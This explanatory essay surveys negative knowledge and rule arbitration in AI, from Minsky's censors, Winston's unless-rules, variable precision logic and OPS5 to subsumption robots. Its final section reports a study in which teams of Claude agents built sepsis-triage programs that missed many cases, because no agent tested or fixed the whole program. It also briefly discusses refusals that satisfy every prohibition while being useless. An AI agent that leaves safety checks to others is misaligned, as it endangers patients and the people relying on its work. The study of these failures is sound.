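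Psychologists have since studied the related question of whether people can keep an unwanted thought from coming to mind. Fradkin and Eldar (2022), in *If you don't let it in*, analysed the answers of 80 people who saw 60 cue words five times each, in random order, and typed a word that each cue brought to mind. Half the participants lost a bonus whenever they repeated an earlier answer to the same cue. Suppose they had already answered "chair" to "table". When they saw "table" again, they should answer faster if they could keep "chair" from coming to mind, because fewer words would compete, and slower if they thought of "chair" and had to reject it.

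People who were told not to repeat words answered more slowly than people who were free to repeat them. Fradkin and Eldar's statistical model estimated that when a repeated word came to mind, people in the first group rejected it about 70% of the time. The model also found that some repeats were prevented from coming to mind. A word that someone had just rejected did not immediately return, and earlier answers gained less strength from use than they did in the other group. In Minsky's terms, people relied mainly on suppressors. But he supposed that people build up censors over a lifetime, so an hour with newly forbidden words is a weak test of them.

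The order not to think about a monkey may also be easier to obey than it sounds. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviews experiments in which people tried not to think about a white bear. They usually thought about it less while trying, unless another task occupied them. Many studies found that the thought came back more often afterwards, but in one meta-analysis this rebound was no longer statistically significant after correcting for bias in small studies. These experiments concern deliberate effort, so they cannot show whether unconscious censors exist.

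### Prohibitions and preferences in training language models

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, gives negative knowledge an even larger role than Minsky did, arguing that prohibitions are a firmer basis for training language models than preferences. In a common training method, people choose the better of two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Cheng objects that "better" depends on who is asking and why, and that qualities such as accuracy, tone and length affect one another, so no number of comparisons can fully define what "better" means. The model instead learns superficial signs of quality, such as agreement with the user.

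In Cheng's account, a fault such as a false statement or a set of instructions for violence is wrong in every context, and one can check for it without considering anything else. Each prohibition removes some possible answers, and later prohibitions never bring them back. Cheng concludes that after enough prohibitions almost any remaining answer will be acceptable.

The conclusion does not follow merely from shrinking the set of possibilities. Someone who removes the even numbers one at a time from the whole numbers rules out another possibility at each step, but never removes an odd number. Likewise, a polite refusal contains no false statements or dangerous instructions, so it could satisfy every prohibition and still be useless. Cheng answers that a language model has already learned from its training text which replies are plausible, so penalising the wrong ones shifts probability towards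 good ones. If so, the model's earlier training supplies the positive knowledge that Minsky said censors lack. Cheng also accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by what they exclude, and would keep preference training for them.

Cheng draws support from the philosopher Karl Popper's observation that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of favourable cases can prove it. One fault is enough to reject an answer, but Popper's observation does not make it easier to establish that an answer has no faults, since that is itself a general claim.

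Minsky and Cheng agree that much expertise consists of knowing what to avoid, but they disagree about how much there is to learn. Cheng expects a finite list of stable prohibitions, whereas Minsky expected an enormous memory because ordinary rules have so many exceptions. Cheng's paper contains no new experiments, and part of its evidence comes from earlier work in which a method that only penalised incorrect reasoning matched standard training methods on mathematics tests. Mathematics is a favourable case because a wrong answer is wrong for everyone. Cheng also lists revealing private information as a prohibited behaviour, but a clinic's assistant that never did so could not give patients their own test results.

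## Rules with exceptions, and what happens when the check is skipped

A clinic's assistant that may never reveal private information becomes useful again if the rule has an exception, such as "do not give out test results unless the person asking is the patient." In the early 1980s Patrick Winston, who had succeeded Minsky as head of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote a program that could attach exceptions like this to its rules. Unlike Minsky's censors, Winston's were part of a working program.

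### Unless conditions and learned censors

*Learning by Augmenting Rules and Accumulating Censors* (Winston, 1982) adds a list of "unless" conditions to the if-then rule. The program may draw the rule's conclusion when the if part holds, unless the facts it already has directly show that one of these conditions is true. A censor is a rule that establishes an unless condition and so blocks another rule.

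The program must show that every if condition is true before the rule can act, but it does not have to show that the unless conditions are false. If it finds no evidence either way about the unless conditions, the rule still acts.

An experiment that Winston and colleagues published in 1983 shows where unless conditions can come from. The program's task was to learn what a cup looks like. It started with a definition of what a cup does (a cup is a stable, liftable, open vessel) and a description of one object, which was light and had a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that pointed upwards. To connect the two, the program drew on its descriptions of other things. A brick helped it to show that the object was stable. A suitcase is graspable because it has a handle, and liftable because it is light and graspable. A bowl provided the argument that the object was an open vessel. The program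 applied these chains of cause and effect to the new object, concluded that it was a cup, and condensed the whole argument into one rule:

- **If** an object is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow,
- **then** it is a cup,
- **unless** it is not stable, not liftable, not graspable or not an open vessel.

The "unless" part lists the intermediate steps of the argument. Each step relies on a causal link that usually holds but can fail. For example, some things with handles can't be grasped.

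A small colander would satisfy the if part of this rule, and the program would wrongly classify it as a cup. The remedy is a censor, a second rule that if the bottom of an object is full of holes, the object is not an open vessel. It blocks the cup rule only for colanders. Winston's program could learn censors the same way it learned ordinary rules, so it could use a case where a rule had given the wrong answer to learn a new one. To learn the colander censor, it could use a description of a sieve with water running out through the holes, as it used the suitcase for the cup.

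A programmer could also prevent the mistake by moving "has no holes" to the if part of the rule. But then the program would have to prove that an object had no holes before recognising it as a cup, and people rarely mention that when they describe cups.

Winston kept using censors for decades. *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System* (Winston, 2014) describes a program that reads short stories in simple English, such as a summary of *Macbeth*, and fills in what the text leaves out. Two of its rules are that killing people harms them and that people become unhappy when somebody harms them. Together these would make King Duncan unhappy about his own murder. A censor in *Genesis Rules*, an MIT course handout, prevents this by specifying that someone who becomes dead cannot become unhappy. It blocks the conclusion whichever rule produces it, so nobody has to write the exception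 into every rule about unhappiness. In the program's retelling of the play, Duncan's murder makes his friend Macduff unhappy but does not make Duncan unhappy.

### New facts that withdraw old conclusions

In 1983 John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote to Winston about the 1982 paper. McCarthy had been thinking about a similar scheme but had not worked it out until he read Winston's. In McCarthy's version every rule has a label, so that other rules can refer to it:

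- *Bird rule for x*: if *x* is a bird, then *x* can fly.
- *Ostrich rule for x*: if *x* is an ostrich, then inhibit the bird rule for *x*.

If a program has only the fact that Joe is a bird, it infers that Joe can fly. If it then receives the fact that Joe is an ostrich, the ostrich rule inhibits the bird rule, and the program no longer infers that Joe can fly. The bird rule still applies to other birds.

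McCarthy pointed out that Winston's program was doing a form of *non-monotonic* reasoning, in which a new fact can invalidate an old conclusion. In ordinary, monotonic logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when you add another premise. A non-monotonic conclusion is less secure because it depends partly on missing information. The program concludes that Joe can fly because it has not found that Joe is an ostrich, so the reliability of the conclusion depends on how thoroughly the program has searched.

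McCarthy also expected difficulties if rules could inhibit each other. For example, one rule might give priority at a junction to ambulances and another to fire engines, with each rule inhibiting the other. When both vehicles arrive together, whichever rule acts first switches off the other, so the result depends on the order of the rules, as it did in the greenhouse. McCarthy was reluctant to allow such arrangements.

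### Checking exceptions only when there is time

Looking for exceptions takes time, and most of the time there are none to find. Michalski and Winston (1985), in *Variable Precision Logic*, proposed that a program in a hurry should be free to skip the search. Their *censored production rules* have the form "if A then B unless C", and they are meant for situations in which B usually follows from A and C is rare. The program always checks the premise, A. It checks C only as far as time allows. It can therefore produce a fast answer first, and with more time it can either become surer of that answer or change it. (In this work "censor" means the exception C itself, and not the rule that establishes it.)

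Logically, "unless" acts here as an exclusive "or", so when A holds, exactly one of B and C is true. Take the rule "if it is Sunday, Ann goes to the park, unless the weather is bad". On this reading, bad weather on a Sunday implies that Ann does not go. McCarthy's inhibition is weaker, because bad weather would only cancel Sunday as a reason for going. A different rule, perhaps about meeting a friend at the park, could still support the conclusion that she goes.

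Michalski and Winston also attached two numbers to each rule. The first is the certainty of the conclusion when the exception is known to be absent. The second is its certainty when it is unknown whether the exception holds, and a program has to rely on this number when it has no time to check.

Jackson's *Elements of Variable Precision Logic Based on Art* (1987) describes how to add parts of this scheme to ART, a commercial language for building expert systems. It suggests diagnosis and real-time control as possible uses.

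### Haddawy's car

Peter Haddawy, who worked with Michalski at the University of Illinois, built a system of this kind and tried it on a small driving problem. His paper, *Implementation of and Experiments with a Variable Precision Logic Inference System* (1986), begins with a self-driving car that has five seconds to decide what to do when a truck pulls out into the road ahead. A program that had to find the best possible action would not finish reasoning before the car hit the truck.

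Haddawy's system represents its confidence in a statement as an interval, [support, plausibility]. *Support* is the lowest probability that the evidence allows, and *plausibility* is the highest. For example, [0.7, 0.8] means that the statement is 70% to 80% likely to be true. The gap between the two numbers measures the uncertainty, so a statement with no evidence for or against it has the interval [0, 1]. The plausibility of a statement is always 1 minus the support for its opposite, so evidence against a statement lowers its plausibility.

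Each rule "if P then D unless C" has four strengths, which a person sets in advance:

- α is how strongly P supports D when the exception is absent.
- β is how strongly P counts against D when the exception holds.
- γ is how strongly P supports D when the system knows nothing about the exception.
- δ is how strongly P counts against D when the system knows nothing about the exception.

With *s* for support and *p* for plausibility, the system calculates the interval for the conclusion as follows.

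| What the system knows about C | Support for D, *s*(D) | Plausibility of D, *p*(D) |
|---|---|---|
| Something | *s*(P) × (1 − *p*(C)) × α | 1 − *s*(P) × *s*(C) × β |
| Nothing | *s*(P) × γ | 1 − *s*(P) × δ |

The formulas in the first row give sensible results in Haddawy's first example, about a bird called Tweety. The rule is that birds fly unless they belong to a special species or are in an unusual condition, and both α and β are 1. When Tweety is certainly dead, the interval for "Tweety flies" is [0, 0]. When the interval for Tweety's death is only [0.7, 0.8], the result is [0, 0.3]. Support stays at zero because nothing rules out the other exceptions, such as Tweety being a penguin. If there is also evidence that Tweety is a kiwi, with interval [0.3, 0.5], the plausibility of flight falls to 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

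In the driving example, the premise is that the car is not going too fast for the distance, and its support is 0.85. The conclusion is that the car can stop in time, unless the road or the brakes are in poor condition. Here α and β are again 1, γ is 0.85 and δ is 0.1.

If the system does not check the exceptions, it uses the second row. Support is then 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, and plausibility is 1 − 0.85 × 0.1, or about 0.92, so it looks as if the car can probably stop.

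With more time, the system follows a chain of rules back from "the road is poor":

1. The car is certainly at a construction site, and the support for pebbles hitting its underside is 0.8. The support for both together is therefore 0.8.
2. These two signs indicate gravel with a strength of 0.9, so the support for gravel is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.
3. Gravel indicates a poor road with a strength of 0.9, so the support for a poor road is 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65.
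4. The plausibility of stopping in time is now 1 − 0.85 × 0.65, or about 0.45.

Support drops to zero, this time because the system has no information about the brakes and so cannot rule out that they are bad. Information that the brakes were good would make little difference. By the same formulas, it would raise support only to 0.06 and leave plausibility at 0.45.

Haddawy ran the query with four time limits. The depth in the next table is the number of rules the system follows back from an exception.

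| Time limit (seconds) | Depth of checking | Time used (seconds) | Interval for "can stop in time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.081 | [0.00, 0.45] |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.032 | [0.72, 0.92] |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.017 | [0.72, 0.92] |
| 0.01 | None | None | No answer |

At a depth of 1, the system found that gravel would make the road poor but stopped before checking whether there was gravel. It took almost twice as long as at a depth of 0 and gave the same answer. With a limit of 0.01 seconds, it reported that it could not answer that quickly, because checking the premise alone could take 0.018 seconds.

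### Why the quick answer was so confident

The quick answer puts the chance of stopping at 72% or more and the careful answer puts it at 45% or less, so the two intervals do not overlap. A rough answer ought to be a vaguer version of the careful one, but the quick interval is narrower, at 20 percentage points against 45. By Haddawy's own measure, the system was less uncertain when it had checked less.

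The extra confidence comes entirely from γ and δ. Without them, the system would have to use the first row of formulas even when it knew nothing about the exception. The interval for C would be [0, 1], and the result for "can stop in time" would be 0.85 × (1 − 1) = 0 for support and 1 − 0 = 1 for plausibility. That interval correctly represents complete ignorance, but it is useless to a car with a truck in front of it. γ and δ allow a more definite result because whoever set them assumed that the road and the brakes are usually fine.

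An unchecked rule can be right very often and still be wrong almost every time its exception holds. For example, a car might brake 900 times on good roads, where it stops in time, and 100 times on gravel, where it does not. A rule that always predicts a safe stop would be right 90% of the time, so a designer could reasonably set its certainty at 0.9. But the rule would be wrong every time on gravel, which is the case the censor is meant to handle.

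Time pressure can make this worse. Trucks may pull out more often at construction sites, which are also where the gravel is. If the car is short of time on 50 of the good-road occasions and 50 of the gravel ones, the unchecked rule is right only half the time when the system relies on it. The figure of 0.9 was correct for braking in general, but the system relies on the unchecked rule only in emergencies, when gravel is more common.

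Haddawy's system could not adjust for this, because time alone determined how far it checked. Before anyone used a set of rules, an analyser worked out how long each possible query would take at each depth. When a query came with a time limit, the system chose the greatest depth that was certain to finish in time and applied it to every exception, without checking the most dangerous or most likely ones first. The facts about the construction site and the pebbles were in its memory from the start, but they were two rules away from the query.

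Haddawy acknowledged another weakness, the system's abrupt switch between the two rows of formulas. If the system had no information about the brakes and a support of only 0.01 for a poor road, it would treat the exception as known, and the result would jump from [0.72, 0.92] to [0, 0.99]. Haddawy suggested blending the two sets of strengths according to how much information the system had about the exception. Blending would remove the jump, but a system that had not yet found any evidence of gravel would still give the confident answer.

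The example shows that the system can be wrong in this way even when every rule is reasonable and the calculation contains no mistakes. Haddawy chose the rules, strengths and facts, and no real car was involved, so the example is not evidence of how often a skipped check would cause an accident.

### Late answers and refusals

Haddawy already replies to this criticism in the story of the truck, where any decision, "even a rough guess, is better than indecision." A careful answer is useless if it arrives after the collision. The argument is strong for a moving car, which cannot avoid acting because it continues towards the truck while the program reasons.

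The example exaggerates the conflict, though. The full check took 0.081 seconds on a 1986 computer, and the car in the story had five seconds, enough for about sixty such checks. The system skipped the check only because Haddawy set limits of 0.05 seconds or less. A realistic set of driving rules would have many more exceptions and much longer chains, so a real car could well run out of time.

Even then, the system has options other than a confident guess or silence. If it returns "probably can stop", the car may brake in a straight line. If it returns "unknown", the car could follow a plan made in advance for that case, such as braking and steering towards the empty verge. The car could also start braking at once and keep checking while it slows down. Michalski and Winston's idea of a fast answer that later reasoning can change works well here, provided that the first action leaves room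 for a second one, since later reasoning cannot undo a collision.

Whether to wait depends on three quantities: the probability *q* that the exception holds, the harm *H* from acting when it does, and the harm *W* from waiting for the check. If the check is reliable and there is a safe alternative when it finds a problem, acting at once causes an average harm of *qH*, and checking first causes a harm of *W*. Skipping the check makes sense only when *qH* is smaller than *W*. With the truck five seconds away, *W* soon becomes very large. *q* also has to reflect the particular situation. Poor roads may be rare in general, but given the evidence in Haddawy's example, the probability of one was at least 65%.

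The balance can be different in operating rooms, which Haddawy names as another possible use. Consider the rule "if the patient has this infection, give penicillin, unless the patient is allergic". Most patients are not allergic, so the rule would rarely be wrong even without the check. But looking up an allergy usually takes a minute or so, most infections will not get much worse in that time, and a severe allergic reaction can kill. If the system cannot finish the check, it should not recommend the drug.

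A system should refuse by default when waiting would do little harm and the action could cause serious, irreversible harm. Examples include deleting the only copy of a patient's records and sending a large payment to an unfamiliar account. The guards that now check AI agents' actions involve the same trade-off between safety and speed, since every check adds a delay.

Haddawy's system refused only when it had no time to check the premise. A designer who wants it to refuse in the penicillin case can therefore move the exception to the if part: "if the patient has this infection and the records show no allergy to penicillin, give penicillin". The system then has to establish that there is no allergy before it can act, however little time it has. This delays treatment for every patient and wrongly blocks penicillin whenever the records are missing, so an unconscious patient without papers would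 get none. The designer needs another rule for such patients, perhaps one that chooses a different antibiotic.

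## Deciding which module acts

Each rule a designer adds for a special case, such as the one for patients without allergy records, makes it more likely that two rules will match at once. Large programs have the same problem with modules, because several may be ready to act when only one can. In the greenhouse example, the program took the first matching rule on its list. Designers of later systems looked for better ways to choose.

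### Fixed precedence in OPS5

OPS5 is a language for writing production systems, developed at Carnegie-Mellon University. It gives each fact a number, called a time tag, whenever a rule creates or changes it, so newer facts have higher numbers. Forgy (1981), in *OPS5 User's Manual*, describes a strategy called LEX that uses these tags to choose among matching rules:

1. Discard any rule that has already acted on the same facts.
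2. Prefer the rule that uses the newest fact. If two rules tie, compare their next newest facts, and so on. If one rule runs out of facts first, the other wins.
3. If they are still tied, prefer the rule with more tests in its conditions.
4. If they are still tied, choose arbitrarily.

Step 1 prevents a rule from acting on the same data forever. Step 2 keeps the program working on its latest subtask. Step 3 favors rules with narrower conditions, on the assumption that they are more likely to suit the cases they match. Forgy argues that these preferences make it easy to add a rule and have it act at the right time.

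The new rule may also change what the old ones do. In the greenhouse, Rule 1 opens the valve if the soil is dry and the valve is closed, Rule 2 sounds the alarm if the valve is open and the tank is low, and Rule 3 fills a low tank. Suppose the tags are 1 for the dry soil, 2 for the closed valve and 3 for the low tank. A programmer now adds Rule 4, which marks the soil reading urgent if the tank is low and the reading is dry but not marked urgent. The table shows what LEX does with and without Rule 4. The numbers in brackets are the tags of the facts each rule uses, newest first.

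| Rules | Cycle | Rules that can act | Rule that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | Rule 1 (2, 1), Rule 3 (3) | 3: the tank fills |
| 1–3 | 2 | Rule 1 (2, 1) | 1: the valve opens |
| 1–4 | 1 | Rule 1 (2, 1), Rule 3 (3), Rule 4 (3, 1) | 4: the soil reading becomes urgent and gets tag 4 |
| 1–4 | 2 | Rule 1 (4, 2), Rule 3 (3) | 1: the valve opens and gets tag 5 |
| 1–4 | 3 | Rule 2 (5, 3), Rule 3 (3) | 2: the alarm sounds |
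| 1–4 | 4 | Rule 3 (3) | 3: the tank fills |

Rule 4 marks the soil reading, which makes that reading the newest fact and puts Rule 1 ahead of Rule 3. The valve now opens before the tank is full, and the alarm sounds, even though Rule 4 does not involve the valve, the tank or the alarm.

OPS5 also offers a strategy called MEA, which first compares how recent the facts matching each rule's first condition are. Programmers can put the current goal in that condition to keep the program working on it. Under MEA, reordering a rule's conditions can change which rule fires, even though the rule's logical meaning stays the same. If the programmer writes Rule 1 as "if the valve is closed and the soil is dry", its first condition matches an older fact than Rule 3's, so the tank fills first and the alarm stays silent.

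Precedence is also weaker than a censor, because the rule that loses can still act later. *KR & R* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) illustrates the preference for specific rules with a rule that birds can fly and a more specific rule that penguins cannot. In OPS5 the penguin rule would act first, but the bird rule would still match on the next cycle and add that the penguin can fly. One of Winston's censors would block that conclusion.

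For firmer control, a programmer can store a fact such as "phase 1", make it a condition of every rule in that phase, and add one rule that changes it to "phase 2". Brachman and Levesque point out that this imitates the control structures of ordinary programs but that complex control remains difficult. It also mixes conditions about the greenhouse with conditions about the current phase, and a reader has to tell them apart.

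### Rules about rules

Randall Davis wanted to state this kind of knowledge separately. *Meta-Rules* (Davis, 1980) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped people build expert systems and used *metarules* to decide which other rules to try and in what order. Davis developed TEIRESIAS with MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, but changed the paper's examples from infections to investments so that more readers could follow them.

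One of the investment rules recommends an electricity company for long-term, low-risk investment if the economy is heading for a recession. A metarule advises that when the leading economic indicators have been rising for months, rules that mention a coming recession are probably not useful. Another advises trying rules that mention low risk before rules that mention high risk when the client is over 60.

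To decide which share to recommend, TEIRESIAS collected all the rules that could answer the question and applied the relevant metarules to that list. It then sorted the list and tried the rules in that order. It removed a rule only if the metarules showed with certainty that the rule would be useless.

If a programmer instead added "the indicators have not been rising" to the conditions of the recession rule, the program could never recommend the electricity company while the indicators were rising, even if a recession was coming. Davis compares the metarule, which postpones an unlikely explanation without ruling it out, to a doctor's approach to a ten-year-old with sudden abdominal pain. The cause might be porphyria, a metabolic disorder that is rare in children, but the doctor would check for appendicitis first.

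Metarules also refer to other rules by their content rather than by name. TEIRESIAS searched the text of each rule for a mention of recession, so a metarule about recession rules would apply to any added later, without needing an update.

Davis wrote only about a dozen complete metarules. He admits that the mechanism was something of "a solution looking for a problem," because MYCIN was still small enough to try every relevant rule. The mechanism also did not check for contradictions, so if one metarule put low-risk rules first and another put them last, the programmer would get no warning.

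Metarules are rules, so they may also need to be put in order. TEIRESIAS allowed any number of levels, with second-order metarules sorting the first-order ones, and stopped at the first level that had no rules. Davis found no use for a second level, though he did little to look for one.

### Schedulers and blackboards

Arbitration was harder in speech recognition, because a program can interpret a few seconds of sound in a vast number of ways. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a program from Carnegie-Mellon that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Its modules communicated through a *blackboard*, a shared store of partial solutions. One module proposed syllables, another proposed words that contained those syllables, and others joined words into phrases or predicted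 which words might come next. The blackboard could hold several incompatible guesses about the same stretch of sound at once.

A scheduler calculated a priority for every waiting action and ran the one with the highest. The priority depended on the guesses that had triggered the action, the changes it would probably make, and the quality of the existing guesses about that part of the sentence. The scheduler also tracked how much computation had passed since the best guesses appeared, so a promising phrase that led nowhere lost priority, much as Minsky's B-brain would interrupt a stuck A-brain. Hayes-Roth and Lesser designed the mechanism so that researchers could test different policies, such as working up from the sounds or down from the grammar.

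Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% of 23 new sentences from one speaker. In a separate experiment with an earlier configuration, the team compared a version that used the scheduler with one that ran every waiting action in rounds, without ranking them. The version with the scheduler got 29% of sentences wrong, against 48% for the other, and took less than half the processing time.

The scheduler helped only where it had reliable ratings. At the word level, the initial guesses included only about 75% of the words the speaker had said, and a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average. Letting the scheduler choose freely among such guesses made the results worse. Erman and colleagues therefore ran the lower levels in a fixed order and used the scheduler only after the program had sequences of words to compare.

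HARPY, another Carnegie-Mellon program, did better than Hearsay-II without any competing modules, partly because its designers had settled in advance how all its knowledge fitted together. They combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the effects of neighbouring words into a single network of 15,000 nodes, and the program looked for the path that best matched the sound. With the same vocabulary as Hearsay-II, it misunderstood 5% of 184 sentences from five speakers and needed about a third of the computation. However, building the network took 13 hours of computer time, and any new kind of knowledge had to fit the network's format.

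Hearsay-II's control knowledge was in the scheduler's formula, where other modules could not change it. In 1985 Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford published BB1, which treated control as a second problem with its own blackboard. Some modules worked on the original task, while others wrote strategies on the control blackboard, such as working on one part of the problem before another. The scheduler used these strategies to rate the waiting actions, so BB1 could change its priorities during a task. But the modules that wrote strategies also had to compete for a turn, and a simple scheduler still chose among them.

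### Layers that override one another

A moving robot has less time to deliberate. In the early 1980s, robots usually built a model of the world, made a plan and then carried it out, but the world could change during planning. A step could also turn out differently from what the plan assumed, so the robot carried out later steps in the wrong situation. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes a common result of this second problem, "running researcher syndrome", in which the robot makes a wrong turn and somebody has to chase it to press its emergency stop.

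Rodney Brooks of MIT introduced the *subsumption architecture* in 1986. It divides control among layers of simple behaviours, all running at once and each connecting sensors to motors without a central plan. A higher layer takes over by replacing a signal inside a lower one. Brooks called this *suppression* when it happened at a component's input and *inhibition* when it happened at an output. (Unlike Minsky's suppressors, the higher layer does not have to recognise anything as a bad idea.)

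Suppose the lowest layer steers the robot away from nearby objects and a higher layer looks for soda cans. To pick up a can, the robot must approach a nearby object, so the higher layer has to override the avoidance behaviour. The higher layer's designer must know which signal to replace and ensure that avoidance resumes as soon as the robot has the can.

Robots of this kind moved around the laboratory quickly without hitting things. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley and Pipitone, who had more trouble when they added layers. Higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so nobody could design the layers separately, and even a small change to a low layer or to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller. The ranking of layers was sometimes artificial, and sometimes the lower layer should have taken priority.

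Brooks had suggested reducing the connections between modules and letting each respond to the others' effects on the world. Hartley and Pipitone rarely found this useful, because similar situations could call for different behaviour. For example, a wall close to the robot's left side is an obstacle if the robot is crossing a room, but a guide if it is following the wall to a door.

Brooks's group built a robot called Herbert to fetch soda cans from offices, but Gat found no record of it completing the whole task without a fault. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, ran dozens of trials without failing. Their higher software layers gave lower ones advice or instructions instead of replacing the lower layers' results. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Herbert had a harder job and a more complicated vision system.

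The robots Tooth and Rocky III could not change tasks unless someone rewrote their programs. Around 1990, several groups solved this by putting a *sequencer* between the fast behaviours and a slow planner. The sequencer chose which behaviour to run at each moment. Gat recommends designing each behaviour to detect its own failures, so that the sequencer can switch to another. In Gat's design the sequencer controlled the planner, while in another the planner controlled the sequencer.

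### Minsky's Critic-Selector model

Minsky wanted a system to choose among ways of thinking as well as among actions. The idea grew out of a robot that he and Seymour Papert built in the 1960s to copy structures made of children's blocks. Singh recounts that no method worked well on its own, even for recognising the shape of a block.

*Thinking*, a draft chapter (Minsky, 2005), proposes a *Critic-Selector* model of the mind. Its critics recognise the type of difficulty a person is in, whereas NOAH's critics looked for faults in a plan. Each critic then tries to turn on a suitable way of thinking. For instance, if the problem seems familiar, a critic might turn on reasoning by analogy, and if it seems too complex, another might replace it with a simpler one.

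When conditions arouse more than one critic, Minsky considers four policies for choosing among them:

- Choose the critic with the highest priority.
- Choose the most strongly aroused critic.
- Choose the critic that gives the most specific advice.
- Let the critics compete in a kind of marketplace.

OPS5's preference for narrower conditions is close to the third policy. Hearsay-II used a version of the first, in which the scheduler kept recalculating the priorities. Minsky thought such policies would work in simple cases and fail in complex ones, but he gave no example.

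Always picking the most strongly aroused critic, or ranking critics by fixed priorities, could lead to repeating a failed method, because neither policy depends on what happened last time. For example, a student attempting a geometry proof may find the problem very familiar. This strongly arouses the analogy critic, so the student tries to copy an earlier proof. If the attempt fails, the problem still looks just as familiar, and picking the most strongly aroused critic would mean trying analogy again. Fixed priorities would give the same result if analogy ranked highest.

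Minsky proposed adding higher-level critics to monitor the selection process. After a series of failures, one of them would switch to a different set of critics. Another would have the person describe the problem in more detail if too many critics were aroused, or more abstractly if too few were. Others would learn from mistakes, such as an action with an irreversible side effect, and revise the collection of critics.

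Minsky discusses Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, as a possible example of critics failing. After an operation on his frontal lobes, Elliot still seemed intelligent, but if someone asked him to sort documents, he might spend the whole day reading one. He also showed hardly any emotion. Damasio suggested that the loss of emotion had damaged Elliot's ability to make decisions. Minsky suggested that Elliot had lost some critics, or their connections, and so could no longer switch into emotional states. The case shows how badly a person can do without a way to switch activities, but it does not show which explanation is right.

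Singh built EM-ONE, a program based on the model, for his 2005 doctoral thesis at MIT. In it, simulated robots assembled simple objects, such as a table, from sticks and boards. Minsky (2008) describes EM-ONE as a small prototype that covered the first three of about six levels of thinking. He hoped a research group could produce a fuller version in five or six years, but he had not found funding. A world of sticks and boards was too small to test whether higher-level critics could manage hundreds of lower-level ones.

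### The price of a fixed top priority

Adding controllers leads to a regress, because two higher-level critics may also disagree, and choosing between them seems to require a critic at the next level. Every program has to end the regress at some point. OPS5 ends with an arbitrary choice, TEIRESIAS stops when it runs out of metarules, and a subsumption robot follows its wiring.

A designer can always end the regress with a fixed priority at the top, which also makes the program's behaviour easier to predict. But the program then cannot reconsider that priority when a case arises that the designer did not expect.

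A simple rule for ranking modules can need more judgement each time a designer repairs it. For example, a delivery robot might put avoiding collisions first, recharging second and deliveries third. If its charger is on a wall, the avoidance module turns the robot away each time it approaches, and eventually the battery runs out. If recharging came first, a robot with a low battery might drive into someone standing in front of the charger. The designer could allow the robot to touch only the charger, but then a coat hanging over the charger would keep the robot from recharging.

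A fixed priority does the least harm when the action it favours is safe even if unnecessary. An emergency stop on the delivery robot can outrank everything else because stopping for no reason only delays a parcel, but the same rule would be disastrous if it switched off an aircraft's engines in flight.

Fixed priorities also do not prevent the interactions seen in the greenhouse. Davis argued that adding a rule should not require a detailed comparison with all the others. With 200 rules there are 19,900 pairs to compare, and even that would not be enough to find every problem. In the greenhouse, Rule 4 caused trouble only by changing the order of two other rules, so a programmer would have had to consider three at once. (This was one reason why large rule bases were hard to maintain.)

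### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Some current systems divide a job among several AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and exchange messages. This assigns each part to an agent, but may leave no agent responsible for the whole job.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, all nine agents ran on the same model. The manager divided the task into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders shared their files but could not message one another.

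In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals.

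The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and scored its programs by the share of sepsis cases they caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team of agents scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A second task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task therefore did not predict how a team would do on the other.

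Having agents check one another's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and reviews by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, none of these closed the gap. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, or telling coders to report concerns to the manager.

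Naming one coder as safety lead worked much better on that task. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any coder's files. The researchers also tested a group chat and a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis (percentage points) | News (percentage points) |
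|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

These gains came with losses on the other goal, since treating more patients costs more and removing popular misinformation reduces views. Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's balance between the two goals as their target. On the sepsis task, having both the lead and the document made teams more cautious than the single agent.

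Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. They had another language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Adjusting for these differences reduced the single agent's advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9.

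That does not prove that the missing checks caused the gap. The researchers assigned the team arrangements but only observed the checking, so something else might have affected both the checking and the score. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

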